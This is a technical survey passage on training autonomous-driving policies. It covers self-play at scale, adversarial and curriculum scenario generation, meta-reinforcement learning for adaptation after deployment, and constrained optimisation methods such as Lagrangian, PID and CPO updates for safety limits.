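A later paper, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, examines how policies trained by self-play perform among other kinds of driver. The policies were trained for 100 billion steps, summed over all vehicles. One group had a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, and another had extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping. The researchers measured how often versions saved during training caused collisions in self-play traffic and in IDM traffic. More training did not close the gap between the two collision rates. The researchers conclude that scale alone does not prepare a policy for other kinds of driver, and they regard Gigaflow's reward conditioning as an effective remedy.

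*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* comes from a team that hopes to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia. Their models performed worse than Gigaflow's, though the team was not trying to match its benchmark scores. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training a single car among recorded and IDM traffic. In the self-play version, the policy also drove up to ten other vehicles. This version received twice as many updates and performed about as well on average over six evaluations. Each version trained on about 900,000 samples, far fewer than Gigaflow used, so the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for self-play at greater scale.

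Self-play can also produce habits that human drivers don't share. If every simulated car brakes to let a merging car in, the policy can learn to merge without waiting for a gap. On a real motorway, the driver behind may speed up instead. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to deployment, and rewards the policy for staying close to a model trained on human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human data to self-play. But imitation ties the policy to the behaviour in the recordings, as *TerraZero* points out about an earlier method of this kind, and part of the appeal of self-play is that it can explore beyond them.

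Other successors replace some of Gigaflow's simplifications. Gigaflow moves all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, with the same "bicycle" model of vehicle motion, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own dynamics, rewards and goals. Large-scale self-play also used to give the policy exact positions from the simulator, whereas *Pictura* (2026) trains the policy on camera images, so that it learns to see and drive together. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also uses images, but replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation in which a teacher supplies the right action for situations the learner gets into. Both use fast, simplified rendering because photorealistic simulators such as CARLA are too slow for training at this scale.

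### Adversarial scenarios

In the methods so far, dangerous situations arise mostly by chance. Adversarial training creates them deliberately. A generator with parameters ψ changes a scenario so as to lower the policy's return, and the policy then trains on the changed version φ′:

maximise over θ, minimise over ψ: E[J(θ, φ′)]

In closed-loop adversarial training, the scenario generator targets the current policy, so the scenarios change as the policy learns. *CAT* (Zhang and Li, 2023) starts from recorded traffic in MetaDrive. A motion-prediction network proposes several paths for a nearby vehicle. The method scores each path by multiplying the probability that a driver would take it, the probability of the policy's path in response, and the probability that the two paths collide. The highest-scoring path replaces the recorded one.

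Suppose a car in the next lane has a 90% chance of staying there, a 5% chance of cutting in sharply and a 0.01% chance of swerving straight into the learner. If the chances of a collision on these paths are 0.1%, 30% and 99%, multiplying the two probabilities for each path gives scores of 0.0009, 0.015 and 0.0001. The method picks the cut-in, which is dangerous but something a real driver might do. Zhang and Li report that training on such scenarios made the policy safer in recorded and adversarial test scenarios.

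CAT changes only how a vehicle in the recording moves, so it can't add a ladder to the road or ice to a bend. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that searching for collisions also has limits. Two collisions can count the same in the generator's objective even if one happened because the policy noticed a vehicle too late and the other because it steered erratically. The generator can therefore keep producing a narrow range of attacks, or exploiting flaws in the simulator, and miss most of the policy's weaknesses.

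In some adversarial scenarios, the policy also can't avoid a crash. If another car drives into the autonomous car's side, braking, steering and accelerating all lead to the same crash penalty, so the penalty can't be used to rank them. The policy can still reduce the penalty by keeping away from traffic altogether, so it may learn to drive far too cautiously.

One remedy is to calculate whether a crash was avoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s behind a truck travelling at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the truck brakes as hard as it can and the car reacts instantly, the car needs a gap of 25²/16 − 20²/16, or about 14 metres, to avoid a collision by braking alone. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind, and also checks whether the car could steer clear in the time left, to find scenarios in which the current policy crashes but a crash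 is physically avoidable. Fine-tuning on these scenarios lowered crash rates in the paper's tests.

### Solvable scenarios at the right difficulty

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., June 2026) tests whether a scenario is solvable by having a rule-based expert drive through it. Its method, AlignADV, builds on CAT. For each recorded scene, the generator proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle. The expert, which is given the exact future path of every vehicle, drives through each version. A proposed path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

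The researchers then fine-tuned the generator on pairs of paths for the same scene, raising the probability of the solvable path relative to the unsolvable one. This cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 (about 4% of all paths) to 20 (about 0.1%). The scenarios stayed about as dangerous, with the average shortest time to collision still near 0.58 seconds.

AlignADV also chooses which scenarios the policy practises. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already described a method that trains a network to predict where a policy will crash and draws those scenarios more often from a fixed library. Mei and colleagues make a similar prediction for a library that grows during training. They record what the policy does in 149 standard situations as a "fingerprint" of its current behaviour. A network then predicts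 the policy's chance of success in a particular scenario from this fingerprint and the actions the policy intends to take there.

The chance of selecting a scenario is proportional to one minus its predicted success, so a scenario with a predicted success of 20% is selected eight times as often as one with 90%. Mei and colleagues call a scenario learnable if it is solvable but still challenging for the current policy. The selection rule considers only difficulty, so the generator has to exclude unsolvable scenarios. The predictions were right 73% of the time, and of the 10% of scenarios rated most likely to end in failure, 88.5% did.

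Mei and colleagues trained on 382 recorded Waymo scenarios, each nine seconds long. They tested on 98 others, once with normal traffic and once with adversarial traffic. They compared AlignADV with plain replay, CAT, and other ways of selecting from the solvable scenarios: at random, by a fixed measure of difficulty, and by the policy's past results.

| Training method | Crash rate, normal | Route completion, normal | Crash rate, adversarial | Route completion, adversarial |
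|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable, random selection | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable, fixed difficulty | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
| Solvable, past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
| AlignADV | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

AlignADV had the best results in both settings, completing 79.30% of the route in normal traffic and 71.66% in adversarial traffic. It also got the crash rate in normal traffic below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, 40.6% fewer than CAT needed.

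The evidence for the solvability filter alone is weaker. When scenarios were selected at random, the filter lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points compared with CAT, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points. Selecting scenarios by predicted success lowered the rate by a further three points. On a test set of 98 scenarios, the total improvement over CAT amounts to about four fewer crashes. These figures are useful for comparing training methods, but even the best policy crashed in more than one in nine ordinary nine-second scenes, which is too often for use on the road.

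A scenario counts as "solvable" even if only a driver who knows the future could solve it. For example, a policy that can't see a car behind a parked lorry may be unable to avoid the car when it pulls out, even if an expert that knows it is coming could do so easily.

### Searching over training distributions

Replay favours realistic scenarios, a conventional curriculum moves from easy to hard ones, and CAT favours dangerous ones. In an October 2026 paper, Ye and colleagues argue that none of these qualities guarantees that a scenario is worth training on. They judge a distribution of scenarios by how well the policy drives after training on it.

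The search starts from 400 recorded Waymo scenarios, plus 1,510 variants with different traffic and 658 adversarial variants made with CAT. Each of 12 rounds compares ten candidate distributions. For each candidate, a policy trains for 25,000 steps and then drives 100 separate scenarios, half from Waymo and half from nuScenes, another collection of recorded traffic. The policy's score combines its success rate, collisions and road departures. The next round starts from the best candidates' trained policies and their distributions, with some random changes to the distributions. The method is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

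The full search takes three million training steps. So that the result could be reused with less computation, Ye and colleagues averaged the successful distributions into a fixed six-stage schedule that takes 300,000 steps. Neither difficulty nor danger rises steadily across the stages. The schedule starts with dense, closely spaced traffic, followed by calm traffic, fast and dense traffic, sparse traffic on complicated roads, slow traffic with wide gaps, and calm traffic again.

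Over five runs per method, the schedule averaged 82.71 out of 100, compared with 80.09 for CAT, 79.77 for an easy-to-hard curriculum and 78.62 for replay. Its success rate on the Waymo test set was 85.4%, against 79.6% for replay. On nuScenes, the gain came from fewer road departures, which fell from 9.4% to 5.3%. The collision rate hardly changed, at 21.9% compared with 22.2% for replay, and CAT's was lower at 20.0%. The nuScenes test was also not unfamiliar, because other nuScenes scenarios were used to help select the distributions.

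Ye and colleagues illustrate the effect of the training distribution with three initially identical policies, each trained for one round on a different distribution. In the same test scenario, one collided, one left the road and one got through. The policy that collided had trained in the densest and fastest traffic with the smallest gaps, while the one that got through had trained in the slowest traffic with the largest gaps. The researchers acknowledge that these cases do not establish a causal effect for any single factor. Speed, density, acceleration and gaps all differed, so any of them, or chance in training, could have caused the collision. Isolating the effect of density would require changing density alone and repeating the training many times.

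The experiments also don't establish that the order of the six stages contributed to the results. When Ye and colleagues replaced the search with random selection, the best score fell from 83.98 to 71.78, but each figure comes from a single run, and they didn't shuffle the stages in either of their two ablations (tests with one part of the method removed). All the experiments used one learning algorithm in one simulator.

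### How far scale weakens the coverage argument

Gigaflow's speed greatly shortens the training times behind the coverage argument. The imaginary programme with ten factors needed 6,200 years of driving, which Gigaflow could simulate in about six days. Increasing the number of factors to fifteen would still multiply the time by 3,125, to 52 years on one such computer or about six months on a hundred. An event that occurs once in a million episodes would turn up 100 times in an hour and a half. For conditions that a simulator includes, rarity and number are therefore much smaller obstacles than real-world driving times suggest.

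More simulated driving does not make a policy safer in conditions that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a policy fails once in three million kilometres in the conditions it trained on, but once in 1,000 kilometres in conditions missing from the simulator, which make up 0.1% of real driving. The missing conditions then cause one failure per million kilometres driven overall, three times as many as the familiar conditions cause. Even if more simulated driving removed every failure in the familiar conditions, the car would still fail once per million kilometres.

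Gigaflow's results in recorded traffic are the best evidence that a policy can handle human drivers without training on human behaviour. But the MetaDrive policies did not improve on Waymo roads when trained on more generated maps, and the self-play policies still drove worse in one kind of traffic than another after 100 billion steps. Gigaflow varied the driving styles as well as the amount of driving, which suggests that breadth explains more of its success than scale does, though no experiment has separated the two at Gigaflow's size.

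Testing with recorded human traffic also checks only one of the simulator's assumptions. The test car still had simulated tyres and brakes, so good results are little evidence of how a real car would handle a wet road. For the same reason, 17.5 years without an incident is limited as proof of safety.

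## The case for refining a broadly trained policy after deployment

Broad training leaves some conditions out, but that alone doesn't justify changing a policy in service, since the changes can do harm too. The argument for refinement has three premises:

1. A fixed policy has to compromise between conditions that it cannot tell apart.
2. Experience in the actual condition removes the need to compromise.
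3. Broad training reduces the experience required, because the vehicle only has to find out which of the conditions it trained for is closest to the present one.

The conclusion is that developers should train the policy broadly and then let it adapt in service, within a safety constraint.

In the earlier wet-road example, the bold policy earned 50 on dry roads and 10 on wet ones, and the cautious policy earned 45 and 40. If one drive in seven is wet, each policy averages 44.3. A car that always detected wet roads correctly and switched to the better policy would average 48.6. If only 1% of drives are wet, the gain from switching shrinks to 0.3 points, because the bold policy is nearly always the better one.

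The compromise is also unnecessary if the car can measure grip directly, because a single fixed policy can then drive more cautiously in the wet than in the dry. The argument for refinement therefore applies only to differences that the policy's inputs don't reveal, such as how readily drivers in a particular city let others merge.

### Training a policy to adapt quickly

Ordinary training on a mixture of tasks aims to maximize a policy's average return across them, whereas meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy to do well in a new task after a small amount of practice in it. Each task is a complete decision process with its own traffic, road and rewards.

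The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). For each training task m, it starts from shared parameters θ and takes one learning step of size η:

θ′ = θ + η∇Jₘ(θ)

Here ∇Jₘ(θ) is the gradient of the expected return in task m. MAML then adjusts θ to raise the average return of the adapted parameters θ′ across the tasks. The shared policy may drive badly before it adapts, as long as a few steps are enough to correct it.

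*Meta Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Change Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared MAML with ordinary pretraining on the same tasks, in which a simulated car had to change lanes before a motorway exit. Both policies trained in light to moderate traffic and then adapted to heavier traffic. Their collision rates were similar at first, but after five learning steps the MAML policy collided in 2% of runs and the pretrained one in 20%. After 40 steps the rates were 0% and 8%. The training objective therefore made a large difference, though the tasks differed only in traffic density.

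MAML did much worse in a study with more varied traffic. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Quick Learner Automated Vehicle Adapting its Roadmanship to Varying Traffic Cultures*, varied the density of traffic, the number of vehicles and the number of "attackers", which are cars trained to provoke collisions. They also tested PEARL, which adapts without changing the policy network's parameters. A second network, the encoder, summarises recent driving in a few numbers, which the policy receives as extra input. The table shows how often each method crashed in new traffic with attackers after learning from different numbers of drives, each up to 200 time steps long.

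| Drives in the new traffic | Plain fine-tuning | MAML | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 19.4% | 59.1% |
| 1 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 24.9% | 0.099% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 31.4% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 13.8% | 36.9% | 0.0062% |

PEARL adapted within two drives, while MAML got steadily worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute MAML's decline to insufficient exploration. In a second set of simulations, which mixed aggressive, normal and conservative drivers, PEARL's crash rate fell from 60.3% to 5.2% over ten drives, and MAML's fell from 50.4% to 31.8%.

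These results support the claim that suitable training reduces the experience needed. However, PEARL's crash rates with attackers add up to about 0.67 crashes over the first ten drives in new traffic, and most of that comes from the first drive. A fixed policy trained in only one kind of traffic crashed in 17.8% of drives, so PEARL's cumulative total is higher for the first three drives and lower from the fourth. A car that behaved like this on a road would have a better-than-even chance of crashing each time it met a new kind of traffic.

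A more recent driving study, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu, 2026), reports no collisions after adaptation. In its simulations, a car merges from a slip road into a lane with eight other vehicles. The tasks differ in how strongly the other drivers prefer to keep their speed. In three tasks examined in detail, a policy trained with a version of MAML came close to the best available policy within about ten learning steps.

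The researchers then ran tests on 50 random tasks with 100 starting positions each. The meta-trained policy had no collisions in the 5,000 runs, while a pretrained policy that had also adapted had six. The meta-trained policy drove slightly faster, at 12.2 metres per second against 11.5, and kept a larger minimum distance from other vehicles, 15.0 metres against 13.2. Its ride was less smooth, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 0.64 m/s³ against 0.12. The 0.64 figure may be an error, because the same number, 0.6424, also appears as the pretrained policy's acceleration.

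The safety result is weaker than the six-to-zero count suggests. If both policies were equally likely to collide, the pretrained one would still have all six collisions by chance one time in 64, and more often if the collisions clustered in a few tasks. By the rule of three, 5,000 runs without a collision only show that the collision rate is below about six per 10,000 merges. The pretrained policy had also learned from a single task, so the experiment did not compare meta-training with ordinary training on a broad range of tasks.

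Yan and colleagues used one shared network for all nine vehicles, so each learning step could also change how the other drivers behaved, whereas in real driving a manufacturer can't update the other drivers. Two of the four reward terms encouraged the vehicles to avoid collisions, but no constraint limited the risk the car took while it adapted.

### Adapting from a safe starting point

Constrained meta-reinforcement learning adds such a limit. Ni and Kamgarpour model each task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the constraint applies from the first real drive.

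During training in a simulator, the algorithm samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set that contains a close match for nearly every task. Two tasks are close if their rewards, constraint values, starting distributions and transition probabilities each differ by at most a small amount ε. For each task in the set, the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy and records its expected return and constraint value. It also finds one policy that is safe in all of them, for instance by repeatedly improving a policy on whichever task it handles worst.

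In the real world, the vehicle starts with the safe policy. The algorithm then:

1. picks the candidate with the highest predicted return;
2. runs a mixture of the safe policy and the candidate, with the candidate's weight starting at zero;
3. compares the average return and constraint value so far with the values predicted for that mixture;
4. discards the candidate if the difference is too large to put down to chance and approximation, and otherwise raises its weight once it has enough data.

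The weight rises slowly at first because the algorithm has to allow for the worst possible candidate. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a safety margin of 0.3, the first weight above zero is about 1.5%. If the predictions continue to hold, the weight passes 90% after another 16 increases.

### What a safe mixture permits

Suppose the constraint allows an average of one near miss per drive. The safe policy averages 0.7 near misses, which gives it a constraint value of +0.3. A candidate that suits some other kind of traffic averages 1.6, so its value here is −0.6. If the candidate has weight α, the mixture meets the constraint when

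(1 − α) × 0.3 + α × (−0.6) ≥ 0

which means that α can be at most one third. At that weight the average is exactly one near miss per drive.

Ni and Kamgarpour define the mixture as drawing one of the two policies at random at the start and following it for every time step. With a weight of one third, the unsafe candidate controls the vehicle for the whole of one drive in three, and passengers on those drives experience an average of 1.6 near misses. The algorithm still counts as safe because its guarantee applies to the average over the random draw and over everything that may happen on the road.

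Redrawing the policy at every time step wouldn't solve this. A car that keeps switching between following a truck and overtaking it may do worse than it would under either policy alone, and the weighted average above would no longer give its constraint value. Preventing a dangerous action on a particular drive requires a separate mechanism, such as a safety filter.

### How much experience the guarantee requires

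Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of real-world samples needed to get within about ε of the best return is

C / (ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵)

where ξ is the safe policy's margin and C is the covering number, the smallest number of tasks that provides a close match for nearly every task in the distribution. "Close" here means within ξε(1 − γ)³, so C itself grows as ξ or ε shrinks. Halving the safety margin thus at least quadruples the experience required.

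The bound for the best comparable method without a training stage has |S|²|A| / (1 − γ) in place of C, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 49 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 96,000. If 100 tasks cover the distribution, the bound with training is nearly a thousand times lower. This formalizes the premise that broad training reduces the experience needed. The premise fails when the tasks are spread widely. If they vary evenly along d independent factors, C grows like (1/ε)ᵈ, and the researchers say the training stage then offers little benefit.

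They also construct a family of tasks in which no algorithm can beat the bound by more than logarithmic factors. The tasks differ only in their transition probabilities, and the learner needs enough samples to tell them apart. This lower bound applies even to algorithms that break the constraint during learning but return a safe, near-optimal policy, so in the worst case, staying safe during learning adds very little to the experience required. Real traffic may be easier to learn than these tasks.

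The paper's only experiment uses a seven-by-seven grid, where a simulated agent has to reach a goal without spending too long in unsafe cells. Its moves sometimes go in a random direction, and the tasks differ only in how often this happens. The best route is a short one between the unsafe areas when moves are reliable, but it is better to go round the edge when they are not. Each step in an unsafe cell adds a penalty of 10, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the expected total must stay at or below 1.5. An agent that enters such a cell once, after five steps, receives a penalty of 5.9, so the limit allows this in about one run in four.

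On ten test tasks, the new algorithm and three earlier ones all stayed within the limit. The new algorithm lost about half as much return while learning as the best of the others. The test confirms that the method works when the tasks can be ordered from easiest to hardest. In that case, a policy that is safe in every task is simple to find. The researchers computed the best policy for the task with the least reliable moves, and that policy is also safe in every easier task.

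Driving would demand far more of the guarantee. With a margin of 0.3, a discount factor of 0.9, a confidence parameter δ of 0.001 and an allowance of ten million runs, the algorithm's formula requires about 870,000 runs with the safe policy alone before the candidate's weight rises above zero. Worst-case formulas are usually pessimistic, and a developer could raise the weight sooner, but the proof would no longer apply.

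### One safe policy and a known range of tasks

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. One is that a single policy satisfies the constraint, with some margin, in every task. Ni and Kamgarpour's example for autonomous driving is a policy that avoids all collisions in every task.

Such a policy may not exist. In some of the previous section's adversarial scenarios, a collision was physically unavoidable. Two tasks can also require opposite responses to the same observation. Suppose that in one city, drivers behind a merging car slow down when it hesitates, while in another they accelerate into the gap. Waiting may be safe in the second city and cause a rear-end collision in the first. The policy must be safe in both before it has learned which city it is in.

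A looser constraint, such as a limit on the average number of near misses, makes a safe policy easier to find but gives a weaker guarantee. A policy that is only just safe doesn't help much either, because cutting the safety margin from 0.3 to 0.03 multiplies the required experience by at least 100.

The other assumption is that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. If the simulator never included sleet, the algorithm has no candidate for sleet and no evidence that the "safe" policy is safe there. The check on predicted values may reveal the mismatch, but only after the car has driven in sleet. Ni and Kamgarpour leave this problem, known as distribution shift, to future work.

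Coverage has gaps even within the distribution. With δ at 0.001, the algorithm draws at least 48 million tasks in the simulator, and the proof shows that at least 99.4% of new tasks will then have a close match. The other 0.6% may include the rare conditions that made full coverage difficult. With the margin and discount factor used above, a close match requires every transition probability to be within about 0.0002. This could require thousands of training tasks if tasks vary evenly along one factor, and tens of millions if they vary along two, so the enumeration problem arises again during training.

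The theory also assumes that the real task stays fixed while the vehicle learns. A city's driving habits may stay much the same for months, but rain can turn to sleet within one drive. When that happens, the averages the algorithm has collected no longer describe the current task.

### The case for leaving the policy alone

The assumption that one policy is safe everywhere also supports an argument against refinement. If such a policy exists, the manufacturer can release it and never change it. Refinement can then improve speed or comfort but not safety, and it can reduce the safety margin. In the near-miss example, moving weight from the safe policy to a faster candidate could raise the average from 0.7 near misses per drive to the limit of one. If no policy is safe everywhere, refinement could make the car safer, but the guarantee no longer applies because it depends on that assumption.

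A fixed policy is also easier to test, because the evidence gathered before release and every mile driven afterwards apply to the same policy. Each refinement produces a policy with a shorter track record, and a change that improves average performance can introduce a failure that the old version didn't have.

A fixed policy can also behave differently in different conditions. PEARL's network keeps the same parameters after training and adapts using a summary of recent driving. A developer could release a single version after testing how it responds to many kinds of recent experience. This offers some of the benefit of refinement without further training after deployment, although the summary is useful only in conditions that resemble those in training. Gigaflow's self-play policy is further evidence for keeping a policy fixed, since it did well in recorded human traffic without having trained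 on any.

The main objection to a fixed, conservative policy is that it can be too cautious. Zhang and colleagues point out that overcautious driving is not acceptable on the road, even though cautious driving is usually safe. A car that waits for a very large gap may never merge, and one that brakes for every doubtful movement can surprise the driver behind. A fixed policy also keeps any weaknesses left after training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained attacker found weaknesses in a fixed policy and caused collisions that were largely the autonomous car's fault.

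The driving experiments don't settle the dispute, because none included an ordinary policy that was trained on the full range of tasks and then left unchanged. In the 2020 lane-change study, the pretrained policy was trained on the same tasks as the MAML policy, but it also continued to learn in the new traffic. The fixed policy in the 2021 study was trained in only one kind of traffic, so its 17.8% crash rate is weak evidence of how often a broadly trained policy would crash.

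Refinement is most promising for conditions that last for many drives and affect all of them, such as local merging habits. Every merge provides evidence, and the improvement helps on every later drive. Refinement helps much less with rare hazards. If a candidate policy crashes whenever a truck sheds its load, and this happens once in a million drives, the crashes change its average cost per drive by about a millionth. The algorithm could accept that candidate and give it almost all the weight before any truck had shed its load.

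## Safety constraints in the learning objective

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) sets a limit on expected cost, but most learning algorithms can only maximise a single score. Researchers therefore either combine reward and cost into one score or restrict how far each update may change the policy. Some of these methods meet the limit only at the end of training, so a car that trains on the road may exceed it while learning.

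### Choosing a fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision. In the earlier truck example, the best policy within the limit of 0.001 collisions per approach overtakes 2% of the time, but no fixed penalty reliably produces it. If the penalty is below 150 points, the policy with the highest return always overtakes, and if it is above 150, that policy never overtakes. At exactly 150, every mixture of the two policies has the same return, so maximizing return does not favor the 2% mixture over the others.

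Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that for some problems no fixed penalty gives the right answer. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The right answer is π/6, but minimising cos x + c sin x, where c is the fixed penalty weight, always gives an end point of the range. If c is below 1, the result is π/2, which breaks the limit, and if c is above 1, it is 0, where cos x is largest.

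Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes repeated training. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that set at least half of a network's parameters to zero. Small changes in the penalty can also have large effects. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned high rewards but violated the safety constraint by a wide margin, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn rewards.

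A penalty that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest penalty that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level ranged from 1 to 30, depending on the task.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties suit soft preferences, which might include a smooth ride. For firm requirements, they also argue that stated limits make developers more accountable, because relaxing a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

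### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It solves

minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over policies: J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

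The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falls while the policy is below it. The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier changes.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1,000, and the algorithm finds the best policy for each value of λ. Because the reward already includes a penalty of 5, overtaking stops being worthwhile when λ exceeds 145.

| Update | λ before | Value of overtaking | Value of following | Expected cost of the best policy | λ after |
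|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 47.25 | 40 | 0.05 | 49 |
| 2 | 49 | 44.80 | 40 | 0.05 | 98 |
| 3 | 98 | 42.35 | 40 | 0.05 | 147 |

At a penalty weight of 147, overtaking is worth 39.90, less than following, so the policy switches to following. Its risk is now 0.001 below the limit, and the weight falls by 1 per update. Three updates later the weight reaches 144, the policy overtakes again, and the weight jumps by 49. From then on, one policy in every 50 always overtakes and the other 49 never do.

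The average cost over these policies is 0.001, as required. But the policy that overtakes has 50 times the permitted cost, and a developer who stops training at that point would release it. Real algorithms change a network gradually, so the swings between policies are less abrupt, but they still occur.

### Breaking the limit during training

If the algorithm tries each policy on 10,000 approaches, the first three policies in the example together cause about 1,500 collisions before the penalty is high enough to prevent them. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) measures this kind of harm as cost regret, the sum of expected violations over training. The first three policies contribute 0.049 each, or 0.147 in total.

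*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the swings in cost to a delay in updating the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty. The multiplier depends on accumulated past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is too high and the policy becomes too cautious. Convergence proofs for the method also assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the limit before training converges.

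Stooke and colleagues adapt the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers that engineers use to regulate machines. Their method adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily the safety cost is penalized, by adding one term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. If the limit is 25, the cost jumps to 35, and the first term has a weight of 0.1, that term immediately raises the multiplier by 1. This increase disappears when the cost returns to 25. They report that the method damped the swings in cost and reduced violations in simulated robot tasks.

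A policy can still exceed its cost limit at the end of training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight simulated robot tasks with two cost limits each and ten runs per setting. Over the last 5% of training, the average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 settings with the ordinary update and in seven with the PID update. In one task with a limit of 10, the cost with the PID update ended at 27.47. But the researchers tried only one PID configuration, without the term for rising cost, so the comparison is weak evidence about a well-tuned controller.

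Results also varied between runs, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce a policy that breaks it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train against a stricter limit than the one they need. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller to reduce the swings, but its tests were also all in simulation.

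### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, recalculates the price from scratch at every update. From the current policy πₖ, it looks for the new policy π that solves

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more return action a brings in state s than the current policy does on average, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. The averages use the new policy's actions in the states that the current policy visits. The new policy may visit other states, so the prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar. The last condition keeps them similar by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

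Suppose the only decision is whether to overtake, and the trust region size δ is 0.01. A policy that overtakes on 2% of approaches can rise to at most about 4.3% in one update, whatever the reward. The trust region also slows recovery. If an untrained policy overtakes on half of approaches, CPO's updates serve only to reduce cost. It takes nine of these updates to reach 2%, and every policy before then exceeds the cost limit.

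Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update from πₖ, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 2.7 collisions per approach. That gives no protection, since one approach can end in at most one collision. To keep the excess down to 0.001, δ would have to be about 1.4 billionths, and learning would be extremely slow.

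In the experiments, CPO did much better than this worst case. It kept the cost of simulated robots close to the limit, while the cost under a Lagrangian method often rose above the limit or fell below it. The four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update, and then its cost rose sharply. Refinement on a road carries the same risk if a car learns a new manoeuvre faster than the Lagrange multiplier can adjust.

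In a later comparison cited by Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and this often works poorly in practice.

The trust region also does little to prevent large changes in behaviour in rare states, because it limits only the average change over all visited states. If a state accounts for one in a million visits, raising the probability of overtaking there from 2% to 100% uses only 0.04% of the allowed change.

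### What a limit on expected cost permits

A policy can satisfy the collision limit and still cause regular crashes. If the limit is 0.001 collisions per approach, a fleet that comes up behind slow trucks 100,000 times a day may have 100 collisions a day.

A policy can also meet the limit on average while being dangerous in a rare condition. Suppose 99% of approaches are on dry roads, where the policy crashes once in 2,000 approaches, and 1% are on wet roads, where it crashes once in 20. Its average crash rate is 0.000995 per approach, just within the limit, although it crashes 100 times as often on wet roads as on dry ones.

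Discounting weakens the limit further. At γ = 0.95 per second, a collision one minute into a drive counts as 0.046 of a collision, so a limit of 0.001 permits a 2.2% chance of a collision at that point.

The algorithm also has to estimate the collision rate from a sample. If the limit is one collision per 1,000 approaches and the true rate is twice that, a sample of 1,000 approaches will still contain no collisions about one time in seven. The Lagrangian update would then lower the penalty on collisions when it should raise it.

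### Constraints in every state

A state-wise constraint requires every state along the drive to be safe. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as h(x) ≤ 0, where h is positive in unsafe states. Checking each future state separately would require infinitely many conditions, so the paper uses a feasibility function F(x), which is at most zero only if the vehicle stays safe indefinitely from state x under its current policy.

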